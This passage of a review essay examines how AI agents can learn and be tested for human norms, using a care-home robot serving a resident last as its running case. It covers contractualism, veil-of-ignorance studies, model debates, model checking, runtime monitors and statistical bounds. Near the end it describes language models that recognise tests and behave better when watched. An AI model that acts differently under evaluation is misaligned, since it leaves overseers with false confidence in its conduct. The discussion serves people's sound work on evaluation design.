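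Adopting Rawls's maximin principle doesn't settle the matter either. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that his theory also requires equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and that he meant his principles for the basic institutions of society. Scholars dispute whether those institutions include private companies. A robot that applies maximin alone to meals is using only part of the theory, outside the setting Rawls intended.

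Defenders of principles can reply that a robot that copies the staff is still acting on a principle, namely that the staff are right. They can also combine several principles, as Woodgate and Ajmeri propose, and let the robot override a norm only when it violates all of them. That would make it harder to impose one person's morality on others, but someone would still have to choose the principles.

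### Asking what people could agree to

Contractualists look for standards that everyone affected could accept. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies this idea to AI systems, arguing that they should follow goals and standards people can agree on despite differing preferences and values. One version requires the agreement to benefit everyone, while a more demanding one requires it to be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

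The difference matters to Lien. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) measure mutual benefit by Nash welfare, which multiplies together everyone's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Suppose that without an agreement, residents would fetch their own food and each get 2 points over three dinners. The present order then scores 7 × 4 × 1 = 28 and taking turns scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If instead Mohammed and Ruth would get 5 points each and Lien, who can't read the menu, would get nothing, the present order scores 4 × 1 × 3 = 12 and taking turns scores 1 × 1 × 6 = 6. The formula then favours serving Lien last because she has the worst alternative. Under the second version, she could arguably reject terms that take advantage of her weak position. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives, including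 the second version's, could replace mutual benefit.

Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Since that is rarely possible, Levine and colleagues propose that an agent choose among cheaper approximations:

- **Actual bargaining.** The people affected, or their representatives, negotiate.
- **Simulated bargaining.** The agent models what each person would want and works out what they would agree to. A simpler method, universalisation, asks what would happen if everyone acted on a proposed rule.
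- **Stored results.** The agent applies a rule, a precedent or a set of weights on people's welfare from an earlier agreement.

The agent should choose the mechanism m with the highest value of

E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C(m)]

where Δuᵢ is person i's gain from the resulting arrangement, C(m) is the cost of using the mechanism, and E averages over the agent's uncertainty. Take the case in which each resident would get 2 points without an agreement. If the robot follows the present order at no cost, the result is worth 28. If it spends 10 on a simulation that reliably leads to taking turns, the result is worth 54. A residents' meeting that costs 25 and has the same outcome is worth 39, so the robot should run the simulation. But if the simulation led to taking turns only half the time and otherwise kept the present order, it would be worth 36, and the robot should call the meeting.

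Subtracting a cost from a product of gains makes the choice depend on the units used to measure those gains. If the meeting cost 40, it would be worth 24, less than the 28 from following the present order. If the robot measured Lien's gains in units one-tenth the size and the cost stayed at 40, the figures would become 600 and 280, and it should call the meeting. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to state the problem. They also report that a simple prompt can encourage a language model to select mechanisms by weighing effort against accuracy. That result doesn't show that a simulated agreement matches the one people would reach.

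A deeper objection is that nobody made the simulated agreement. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Lien hasn't consented to anything if the robot only imagines her consenting. The simulation is also likely to be least accurate for her. Levine and colleagues allow an agent to fill gaps in its knowledge of a person with reasonable assumptions, and a robot that can't talk to Lien would need many such assumptions.

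Contractualists can answer that the simulation tests whether an arrangement can be justified to Lien and doesn't bind her as a promise would. Levine and colleagues also think actual bargaining is especially important in new situations where several parties need a definite agreement. The robot can therefore treat its simulation as a guess and check it with Lien through a translator.

People might also fail to agree on anything. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that when a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree lose only the benefits they would have gained by cooperating. It also argues that combining everyone's preferences would cause sharper conflict, because someone would have to decide how to weigh them. The first reply doesn't help at dinner, because somebody has to be served first even if people disagree about the order.

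### Looking for a fair procedure

Gabriel suggests three ways to choose principles for AI when people continue to disagree. One is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Another is to ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. The third is to combine people's views through voting and discussion. He adds that some practices may be so oppressive that designers should build in limits even where most people support those practices.

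Human rights could provide such a limit, but they leave much undecided. Rights against being harmed have wide support but don't determine what a robot should prioritise, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. General principles have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these principles mean.

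*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that developers have to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. Otherwise, an institution's incentives can distort what people want. For example, a platform turns a user's wish for meaningful connection into a count of daily users, and then into revenue for its owners. In the care home, a bonus for fast meal service could lead the robot to start with whoever orders most quickly, which would again put Lien last.

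*Full-Stack Alignment* recommends methods such as Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to in a difficult choice. Participants then judge which of two values it would be wiser to follow in that situation. In a test with a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, the hope is that such methods will eventually let AI representatives negotiate for the public when a company's AI plans a project too quickly for ordinary politics to respond, but the paper describes this general approach as "still mostly theoretical". *Normative alignment*, the abstract of a conference talk, also calls for pluralism and representative public input, to prevent "algorithmic paternalism".

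Procedures favour some people too. Gabriel notes that private companies produced the largest share of the ethics documents, and that Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. A house meeting in the majority language would favour residents who speak it well. Taking turns would leave Mohammed worse off and would not benefit Ruth, so if the three residents voted on it, Lien could easily fail to get a majority.

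No procedure is completely neutral, but some are better than others. Gabriel's tests include whether a procedure involves everyone willing to cooperate, gives concrete guidance, produces principles that last, and can deal with moral errors that almost everyone shares. The residents could agree that a meeting with an interpreter is fairer than one without, even if they disagree about justice.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

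Rawls asked which principles people would choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. He predicted they would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted they would maximise the overall return. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants, or 2,101 after exclusions.

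Each participant collected trees in a group with three computer-controlled players and had help from an AI assistant. Some positions offered far more trees than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players in the best positions. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, and others didn't.

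| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Participants read a description of the game | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Same design, with a larger sample | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played in a virtual world | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | The principles were labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

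The odds ratio is the odds that participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, divided by the same odds for participants who knew their position. For example, if half of the informed participants made that choice, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did. The second and third studies give the most reliable estimates, because the intervals in the smaller studies are very wide.

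After the game, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new position and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among participants who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to lose by it, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%. In the fourth and fifth studies, the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept a choice that now put them at a disadvantage.

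Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil works by making people consider fairness. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%. But participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to call that fair. Wording may also matter, since the effect in the fifth study wasn't significant once the labels no longer mentioned disadvantage, though the sample was so small that the study could have missed a real effect.

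The experiments support the claim that people are more willing to have an AI assistant help the worst-off when they don't know their own position. Participants had only two options, so the experiments don't show that maximin is people's favourite principle. In earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, people favoured combining a guaranteed minimum with maximisation. Weidinger and colleagues' participants also knew their own moral beliefs, which Rawls's veil would have hidden. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say they hope for tests with other uses of AI and in more regions and cultures.

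Even if every such test succeeded, the is-ought gap would remain. The results would justify a principle only if choices people make without knowing their own position are fair. That premise is more plausible than saying that whatever a group approves of is right, because people who benefit from the present order can't use such choices to protect their advantage.

### A debate between language models

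Language models might also deliberate on people's behalf. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of agents debate how to share scarce hospital resources among groups of eight invented patients. The agents ran on two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. One agent in each pair consulted documents on an ethical theory. Its opponent either had no assigned theory or was told to put some demographic groups ahead of clinical need. The 50 groups of patients, six theories and two kinds of opponent gave 600 debates of three rounds each.

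A patient's score was the share of the needed kinds of resource that they received. Any amount counted, so one hour of nursing fully met a need for nursing. For five of the theories, the table gives the average score of the worst-off patient in the agents' final proposals. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to helping disadvantaged people, and care ethics emphasises relationships and vulnerability.

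| Ethical theory | Agent with the theory, against a neutral opponent | Agent with the theory, against a biased opponent | Biased opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

These figures don't establish Chaki and colleagues' conclusions that fairness can emerge from debate and that two agents can jointly reach a fairer allocation than either would have reached alone. They score each agent's final proposal separately and include neither a joint allocation nor the first-round proposals. They do show that the two sides were still far apart after three rounds. The biased agent's proposals were much better for the worst-off patient when its partner was prioritarian, so debate may have moderated it, but confirming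 this would require its first-round proposals. The agents with a theory also did slightly worse for the worst-off patient when they faced a biased opponent, so each side may have influenced the other.

The results show more clearly that giving an agent a theory doesn't ensure that the agent follows it well. The Rawlsian agent should have done best for the worst-off patient, but the egalitarian, prioritarian and care-ethics agents all did better. The utilitarian agent scored 5.170 on expected survival, the measure meant to capture its theory, below the prioritarian agent's 5.541. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models have a built-in leaning towards prioritarianism. The models may also be bad at working out which allocation a theory recommends.

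### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Chaki and colleagues attribute the limits of such debates to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The theorem concerns rules that turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever rankings individuals have.
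- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose Mohammed ranks a walk first, then a film, then music. Ruth ranks a film first, then music, then a walk, and Lien ranks music first, then a walk, then a film. By two votes to one, the residents prefer the walk to the film, the film to music, and music to the walk, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking.

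Arrow's theorem doesn't prove Chaki and colleagues' conclusion that no debate protocol can guarantee a fair outcome. Its conditions don't define a fair outcome, and two agents settling one allocation don't need a rule that can handle every possible set of rankings. The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, such as keeping the present serving order or taking turns. It doesn't rule out methods that use more information than rankings, such as maximin, which compares how well off people are. People who talk to one another may also change their rankings or drop an option that causes the conflict.

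The theorem rules out any formula that turns everyone's rankings into a group decision and meets all four conditions. Designers have to give up one of the conditions or collect more information, and people can disagree about which to do. Gabriel warns that a vote on how to vote could raise the same problem. Like the economist Amartya Sen, he treats designing such procedures as an art, in which people can compare the faults of different proposals through open discussion.

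### Comply, object, refuse or ask

At dinner tonight, the robot can follow the serving order, follow it and object, refuse to follow it, or ask somebody what to do. Applied to Lien's case, the four approaches would roughly recommend the following:

| Approach | What to do about the serving order | When to refuse to follow a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Join the group's order | Comply, and object through the residents' committee | When a higher authority, such as a court, forbids it |
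| Apply a principle | Refuse, and serve the residents in turn | When the principle condemns it |
| Look for an agreement | Ask the residents, or simulate their agreement if asking costs too much | When someone affected could reasonably reject it |
| Use a fair procedure | Comply for now, and ask for a decision in which Lien can take part | When it violates a basic right |

The approaches give more similar answers when more is at stake. Suppose the staff also gave Lien less pain relief than she needs because she complains less than the others. That would probably break the law and the usual moral principles, no agreement she could reasonably be expected to accept would allow it, and it would threaten her right to health care. Under all four approaches, the robot should not go along with it. Waiting for a meeting would also be worse for Lien than it is with the serving order, because she would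 be left in pain rather than with another cold dinner.

Refusing can also do harm. If the robot stopped serving dinner in protest, Lien would go hungry with everyone else, so it should still serve dinner but not in the order the norm sets. A supplier that programmed its robots to defy such norms would affect every care home that bought one, whereas a nurse who defied the norm would affect only one home. That is a reason for the robot to ask first when a delay does little harm.

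The answer depends on whom the robot asks. The staff would probably tell it to serve Lien last, and an objection that only the cook reads would change nothing. The robot should ask Lien, in her own language, and pass her answer to someone with the authority to change the serving order.

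## How can one check that an agent meets human normative standards?

To test whether the care-home robot follows the house's norms, testers first need to know what those norms are. They could ask residents and staff whether it is acceptable to serve Lien last. Such a survey is cheap and measures people's own opinions, but people may give the answer that makes them look good, and an opinion that many people hold privately is not yet a norm.

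A *vignette experiment* asks people to judge short invented cases that differ in known ways. Testers could describe a robot that enters a room after nobody answers its knock, and vary whether there was a thud, whether the resident is deaf and whether it is night, which gives eight versions. If 10% of people accept the entry without a thud and 85% accept it with one, the thud raises acceptance by 75 percentage points. Vignettes are good for finding exceptions that a general question about knocking would miss. They can't show whether a feature matters if nobody thought to vary it, and people may judge a written case more strictly than a real one.

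Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, set out to measure the norm itself. In their coordination game, participants rated every action available in a situation on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and earned money by matching other people's ratings. Krupka and Weber then used one group's ratings to predict how a different group would divide money. In their model, the utility of an action a is

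u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

where π(a) is the money the action brings, V is what that money is worth to the person, N(a) is the action's appropriateness on a scale from −1 to 1, and γ is how much the person cares about norms. Across several experiments, people behaved as if they would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate. This consistency is good evidence that the ratings capture something that affects behaviour.

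The survey and the coordination game can give opposite answers. Suppose that eight of the home's twelve staff privately dislike serving Lien last, but each assumes that the others approve. Those eight would object to the practice in a survey, but most of the staff would rate it as appropriate in the game, because they are predicting one another's answers. Although neither method can establish whether the norm is just, the game is better for predicting what the staff will punish in the near term, and the survey for predicting whether they would keep the norm after discussing it openly.

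### When an average hides a split

Testers usually summarise such ratings as an average. Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2025) observe that research on what people's peers do has the same habit. Suppose that 20 people in each of two care homes rate a robot that calls residents by their first names, and the testers score the four answers as −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1:

| | Very inappropriate | Somewhat inappropriate | Somewhat appropriate | Very appropriate | Average |
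|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Home 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Nobody in the first home has a strong preference, but in the second, the robot will offend half the people it talks to unless it learns who prefers what. Testers therefore need to report the whole distribution of preferences.

The coordination game can hide a disagreement about norms even from a tester who looks at the distribution of answers. If 14 residents share one norm and 6 share another, members of the smaller group who want to match a random resident should give the larger group's answer. Testers can avoid this by specifying whom to match. In *When in Rome*, a study of tipping and punctuality, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) had participants born inside and outside the United States match either someone from the same university or someone selected by birthplace.

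The answers might also depend on who stands to gain. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a paper also titled *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, asked people who gave money, people who received it and uninvolved third parties about the norms for giving, and found that the norms they reported were stable across the three groups. This is reassuring for a one-off division of money but weaker evidence about a house where the same resident gets cold soup every evening, so the testers should still collect answers from staff, residents and Lien separately.

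### Why the same behaviour can have different motives

Once the testers know the norms, they may not be able to tell whether the robot shares them by watching it for a few days. A robot may knock because it gives weight to privacy, or because it has learned that nurses scold it when it doesn't. Robots with these different motives would behave the same way while nurses are present, but could behave differently when they are gone.

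Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, measured how serious this problem is in a very simple setting. They used the ultimatum game, with 1,000 units for a proposer and a responder to divide. The proposers were simulated agents that chose their demands by the formula

demand = w × v + (1 − w) × n

where v is the demand that best fits the proposer's own balance between wealth and fairness, n is what it takes to be the norm, and w is the weight it puts on its values. Once a proposer has seen both acceptances and rejections, its n is halfway between the highest demand that responders have accepted and the lowest they have rejected.

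Suppose an observer sees a demand of 650 when n is 600. At least three quite different proposers could have made it:

| Proposer | v | w | Demand if n = 600 | Demand if n = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only its values | 650 | 1 | 650 | 650 |
| Weighs values and norm equally | 700 | 0.5 | 650 | 700 |
| Mostly follows the norm | 800 | 0.25 | 650 | 725 |

The observer can tell them apart only if the norm changes.

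Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ran the game 100 times and used a program to test every combination of weights, in small steps, to find those that fitted each proposer's demands. With data from one to four rounds, an average of 69.2 combinations fitted the same behaviour. After ten rounds, the program found a single best combination in only 57.4% of cases, even though it had been given the exact formula that the proposers used.

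The program was then allowed to interact with the proposer. In one version, it played as the responder and chose replies that would widen the range of norms the proposer experienced. This raised the share of unique answers to 86.7% but took 8.2 extra interactions on average. In the other version, it asked hypothetical questions, such as what the proposer would have demanded next if the responder in an earlier round had rejected its offer. This achieved 83.5% with only 1.8 extra interactions. Hypothetical questions seem to offer the better trade-off, but the simulated proposers answered them perfectly, and a person might not remember the earlier round. The simulated proposers also drifted away from human behaviour. By round ten they demanded 647 on average, compared with 584 for people in the experiments used to calibrate them.

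More recent work has moved from single offers to long sequences of actions. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) present a method that first learns what each value means in a particular setting. It learns this from pairs of courses of action, each labelled with which one serves the value better and by how much. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to estimate how much weight an agent gives to each value.

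In a simulated fire, the method recovered the weights on professionalism and on saving lives almost exactly, but it was less accurate in a simulation of drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. One driver gave comfort a weight of 0.33, efficiency 0.67 and sustainability 0, which the method estimated as 0.41, 0.45 and 0.15. The estimated weights still reproduced the driver's routes perfectly. Roads that save time tend to save fuel as well, so one could not tell from the routes which of the two the driver cared about. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared random pairs of routes, including poor ones, the estimated weights predicted the driver's preference only 95% of the time. In practice, a new road that was fast but wasted fuel could expose the same error.

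Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on what the values mean, that an agent combines them as a weighted sum, and that it chooses rationally. Real people may meet none of these conditions. The lesson for the care home is that the testers should look for situations in which the possible motives lead to different actions. For example, they should test the robot at night with no nurse nearby, as well as during the morning round.

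### Proving that a norm holds

*Model checking* is the only one of the usual methods that can prove an agent will never break a norm. The testers write a formal model, which lists the possible states, the actions the agent may take in each one and the states that could follow. They then write the norm in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The knocking norm becomes

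always (enter → answered or fall)

which means that whenever the robot enters, somebody has answered or fallen. A program called a model checker examines every state the robot could reach. It either confirms that the norm holds in all of them or produces a *counterexample*, a sequence of steps that ends in a breach.

Suppose that in the counterexample, the robot knocks, Ruth answers, and the robot then notices that it has forgotten the spoon. It goes back to the kitchen, returns ten minutes later and walks in without knocking again, because its memory still contains "answered". A tester who ran ordinary deliveries might never encounter this case, but the model checker would find the fault as long as the model included the possibility of a forgotten spoon.

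Some versions calculate probabilities. If the robot's microphone mistakes a noise for an answer at 1% of unanswered doors, and the robot meets 20 such doors a day, the chance of at least one wrongful entry a day is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The manager can then decide whether to pay for a better microphone.

The proof applies to the model and not directly to the building. If the model leaves out microphone errors, an agent proven to follow the norm can still break it in practice. The number of states in a model also grows quickly. Twenty residents, each in one of five rooms, give 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion, even without any trays in the model. Model checkers can group similar states, but designers still have to leave a great deal out.

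The method suits a small reinforcement-learning agent whose policy is a table of states and actions. Nobody can write down a language model's behaviour in this form, but testers can sometimes check the ordinary software around the model instead, such as a door controller that refuses to open until it has registered an answer. That check proves something only about the door. This may be enough for this norm, but a door controller can't enforce others, such as a norm against gossiping.

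### Watching for breaches

In *runtime monitoring*, a separate program reads the stream of events as the agent works, tracks which norms are in force and reports any breach. The monitor doesn't predict the agent's actions and needs no model of the agent, so it works equally well for a learned policy and a language model. It can check an action after it happens, whereas a supervisor that blocks forbidden actions has to check them in advance.

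The form of a norm determines whether and when a monitor can report a breach. The monitor can report a breach of "never enter unanswered" as soon as the robot crosses the threshold. For "bring lunch by one", it has to wait until one o'clock. It can never report a breach of "answer the call bell eventually", because the robot might still answer later. The manager has to add a deadline to that norm before a breach can be detected.

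If the monitor recognises every relevant event correctly, it will catch every breach of the norms it covers. However, it can't assess situations that have not yet happened, and it reports a breach only after the robot has entered Ruth's room.

Recognizing breaches is the weak point of monitoring, especially for norms about manners. Suppose a monitor for rudeness catches 95% of rude remarks and wrongly flags 1% of polite ones, and one remark in 1,000 is rude. Out of 100,000 remarks, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9% of its reports will be right. A nurse who has to read every report will soon stop reading them. The testers could raise the threshold for a report, but the monitor would then miss more real breaches.

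### A short exam

A monitor may take months to gather enough evidence. In 2021, Daniel Brown and colleagues asked how few questions a tester would need to check an agent's alignment, a problem they called *value alignment verification*. They had in mind something like a driving test, which is short but is supposed to show that a person can handle roads it didn't cover.

Their exact version assumes that the agent is rational and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the only features are minutes of delay and intrusions on privacy, and the robot treats one intrusion as being as bad as c minutes of delay. Knocking and waiting takes 2 minutes. Fetching a nurse to open the door takes 10. The house wants the robot to wait 2 minutes to avoid an intrusion, but not 10. Any c between 2 and 10 produces the right choices, so the tester needs only two questions:

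- Would the robot accept a delay of 2 minutes to avoid an intrusion? (It should.)
- Would it accept a delay of 10 minutes? (It shouldn't.)

A robot that passes will choose correctly at every door in the building, as long as these are the only options. The tester never has to find out what c is. This makes verification easier than estimating someone's values, because it doesn't matter that many different weights fit the answers if all of them lead to acceptable behaviour.

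The guarantee depends on the list of options. If the home installs an intercom that takes 5 minutes to use, a robot with c = 3 will ignore it and one with c = 8 will use it, though both passed the exam. The guarantee also depends on the list of features, since Ruth dislikes surprises and the exam has no question about them.

For a language-model agent, the assumption of rationality is the hardest to accept. The agent may answer the tester's question one way and act another way, or change its answer when the tester rephrases the question. Brown and colleagues also proposed approximate tests for agents whose rewards the tester can't inspect, but these lose some of the certainty that makes the idea attractive.

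### Searching for unfair situations

An exam works best when the testers already know what could go wrong. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, instead use a search program to find situations in which a trained team of agents ends up with unequal rewards. They measure equality with Jain's fairness index:

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / [n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)]

where each x is one agent's total reward. The index is 1 if all the agents get the same and 1/n if one gets everything. Among the robot's plans for a free afternoon, plan A, with benefits of 12, 8 and 1, scores 0.70, and plan C, with 9, 6 and 4, scores 0.90. Wang and Xie count a run as a failure if it scores 0.80 or less in their navigation and pursuit games. In their foraging game the limit is 0.67, which is what three agents score when two share the reward equally and the third gets nothing.

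The search works like animal breeding:

1. The program runs the trained agents many times from random starting points.
2. It ranks the runs by how unfair it predicts they are and by how undecided the agents were between actions. A small change at an undecided moment is more likely to alter the result.
3. It creates variants of the most promising runs. For example, it returns to one moment in a run, moves the agents a little and lets them continue from there.
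4. It keeps the best candidates and repeats the process.

The program reports a failure only after it has run the situation and measured J, so a wrong prediction wastes time but doesn't produce a false report.

Wang and Xie tested agents trained with two learning algorithms in each of the three games. Their method found more failures than random testing and three other search methods in all six combinations. In the pursuit game, for instance, it found an average of 4,523 failures for one of the algorithms, against 883 with random testing. Most of this advantage came from the ranking step, since the same search without it found 1,046.

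The size of FairTest's advantage is less certain. Each method was supposed to run 18,000 episodes, but FairTest's reported average in one version of the foraging game was 20,592 failures. The 18,000 may leave out the 7,500 random runs at the start of each of the three rounds. If so, FairTest ran more episodes than its rivals, and part of its lead comes from those extra episodes.

The method requires a numerical measure of fairness and a simulator that testers can restart from any moment. Every failure it reports occurred in that simulator, but a search that finds no failures does not guarantee that none exist. Some reported failures may start from positions that the agents would never reach by themselves.

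FairTest's results also don't give a failure rate. In the navigation game, random testing found about 84 unfair runs in 18,000 for one algorithm, or 0.5%. FairTest found 1,127 because it searches for them, so its count is a poor estimate of how often unfairness occurs in ordinary use. Wang and Xie measure fairness by comparing the agents' own rewards. A care home would need a different measure, because its manager cares about how the residents fare, not whether one robot does all the work.

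### What a clean record shows

To estimate how often the robot breaks a norm, the testers need episodes chosen at random from the situations it will face. Suppose they run 300 and see no breach. The true breach rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

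(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes.

| Independent episodes without a breach | 95% upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An upper bound of 1% may not be low enough. A robot that enters 60 rooms a day could have this test record and still break the knocking norm about four times a week. If the testers had seen one breach in the 300 episodes, the upper bound would have been about 1.6%.

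This calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and that the developers have not used them to correct the robot. If the testers ran 30 situations ten times each, and the robot did the same thing every time, the 300 episodes count as only 30 and the bound is 9.5%. If the developers correct the robot after each breach and rerun the same episodes until it passes, the bound is invalid because they have fitted the robot to the test.

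The bound also applies only to situations like those tested. If a resident has fallen at one visit in 500, there is a 55% chance that 300 random visits include no fall, and the testers would then learn nothing about whether the robot enters when it should. They need a separate set of episodes for falls, with its own bound. They also need a separate set and bound for Lien, because if she accounts for one visit in 40, a robot that treats her badly could still have an excellent average.

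### Measuring both results and conduct

The testers also have to decide what to measure. *Outcome measures*, such as the Gini index or the benefit to the worst-off resident, describe what people end up with, while *process measures*, such as the share of actions that comply with a norm, describe how the robot behaved. A robot can score well on one and poorly on the other because, as Krupka and Weber stress, norms usually apply to actions rather than outcomes. People may approve of one action but not another that has the same result.

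The serving order, which gives Mohammed 9 points, Ruth 6 and Lien 3 over three dinners, shows how far apart the measures can be.

| Robot | Dinners that follow the norm of serving Lien last | Gini index of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the serving order | 3 of 3 | 0.22 |
| Takes turns | 1 of 3 | 0 |

A tester would prefer the first robot based on compliance alone, but the second based on the Gini index alone. This disagreement between the measures is useful because it points to a norm that someone should examine.

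An agent can also score well on outcomes while behaving badly. A robot could equalise the residents' supply of biscuits by taking some from Mohammed's room while he slept. This would improve the Gini index, and only a process measure would record the theft. A robot can also reach a perfect Gini index by giving everyone the same very small benefit, so the testers should report the total benefit and the lowest individual benefit alongside the index.

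Combining all these figures into one score would defeat the purpose of measuring them separately. If compliance and equality each counted for half, a robot could offset theft by distributing biscuits more evenly. Reporting the figures separately lets the people affected decide how to trade them off, but it also makes it harder to say which of two robots is better.

### When a good score misleads

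A language model may pass a test by recalling common norms from its training data, so Wynn and colleagues invented the norms in their test. The training data may even contain the test itself if the testers published it. Testers can also detect recall by reversing a familiar norm. Suppose everyone in one wing opens the door slowly and speaks softly instead of knocking, because sudden noises frighten the residents. If the robot follows the local norm in 95% of episodes in the ordinary wing but only 40% in this one, the 95% mostly reflects recall.

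A reinforcement-learning agent that starts with no knowledge of people poses a different risk from one that can recall norms from books. It can memorise the rooms and layouts in which it trained, so its testers need new layouts more than new norms.

A more serious problem arises if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. Some language models have stated in their reasoning that a test scenario looked like a test. Artificial scenarios are often recognisable by their tidy descriptions, unlikely coincidences or obvious temptations. The problem can arise even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, because it may simply have learned to behave carefully in such situations.

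Suppose the robot breaks a norm in 5% of ordinary episodes but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. It will then break the norm in only 0.5% of test episodes. There is a 22% chance that 300 test episodes will contain no breach, in which case the testers will report an upper bound of 1% for a robot whose rate in ordinary episodes is 5%. More episodes of the same kind would bring their estimate closer to 0.5%, not 5%. A proof about the door controller would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. An exam made up of direct questions is probably the most vulnerable to this problem, because it is the easiest kind of test to recognise.

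Testers can make it harder for the model to recognize a test by building scenarios from records of real use, with the clutter left in. They can also compare the breach rate in tests with the rate that a monitor finds in daily work. If the robot breaches norms much more often at work, the tests are unrepresentative in some way, whether or not the model recognized them. This comparison requires letting the robot into the house before the testers are sure of it, so it makes sense to begin with tasks in which a breach would do little harm.

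Even a sound test result can go out of date as new residents arrive, staff leave, and people change their minds. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents, which implies that no single test can complete it. If one in fifty of the house's norms changed each month, more than a fifth would have changed after a year. A robot that still passed last year's test might then be following rules that people no longer keep.

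The home can repeat the coordination game every few months and retest the robot on whatever has changed. It should also retest after every software update, since an update changes the robot even if the home stays the same. But it can't easily separate the effects of changes in the robot from those of changes in the home. McKinlay and colleagues point out that autonomous agents may shape the development of human values as well as act on them. If the robot serves Lien last every evening for a year, the staff may come to regard that order as more natural, and the next round of ratings will make the robot look better aligned.

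## How well do current AI agents keep to human norms?

To follow the norms of a care home, a robot has to recognize familiar norms, predict how people will react when one is broken, learn the norms specific to that home, and act on all of them while doing tasks such as carrying trays. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, almost always with language models in written tests or simple simulations. The models are very good at recognizing familiar American norms but have serious weaknesses in the other three abilities.

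### Knowing familiar norms

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. A group of 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four language models to estimate each scenario's average rating, then compared each model's error with each person's distance from the average.

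| Model | Average error | People with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

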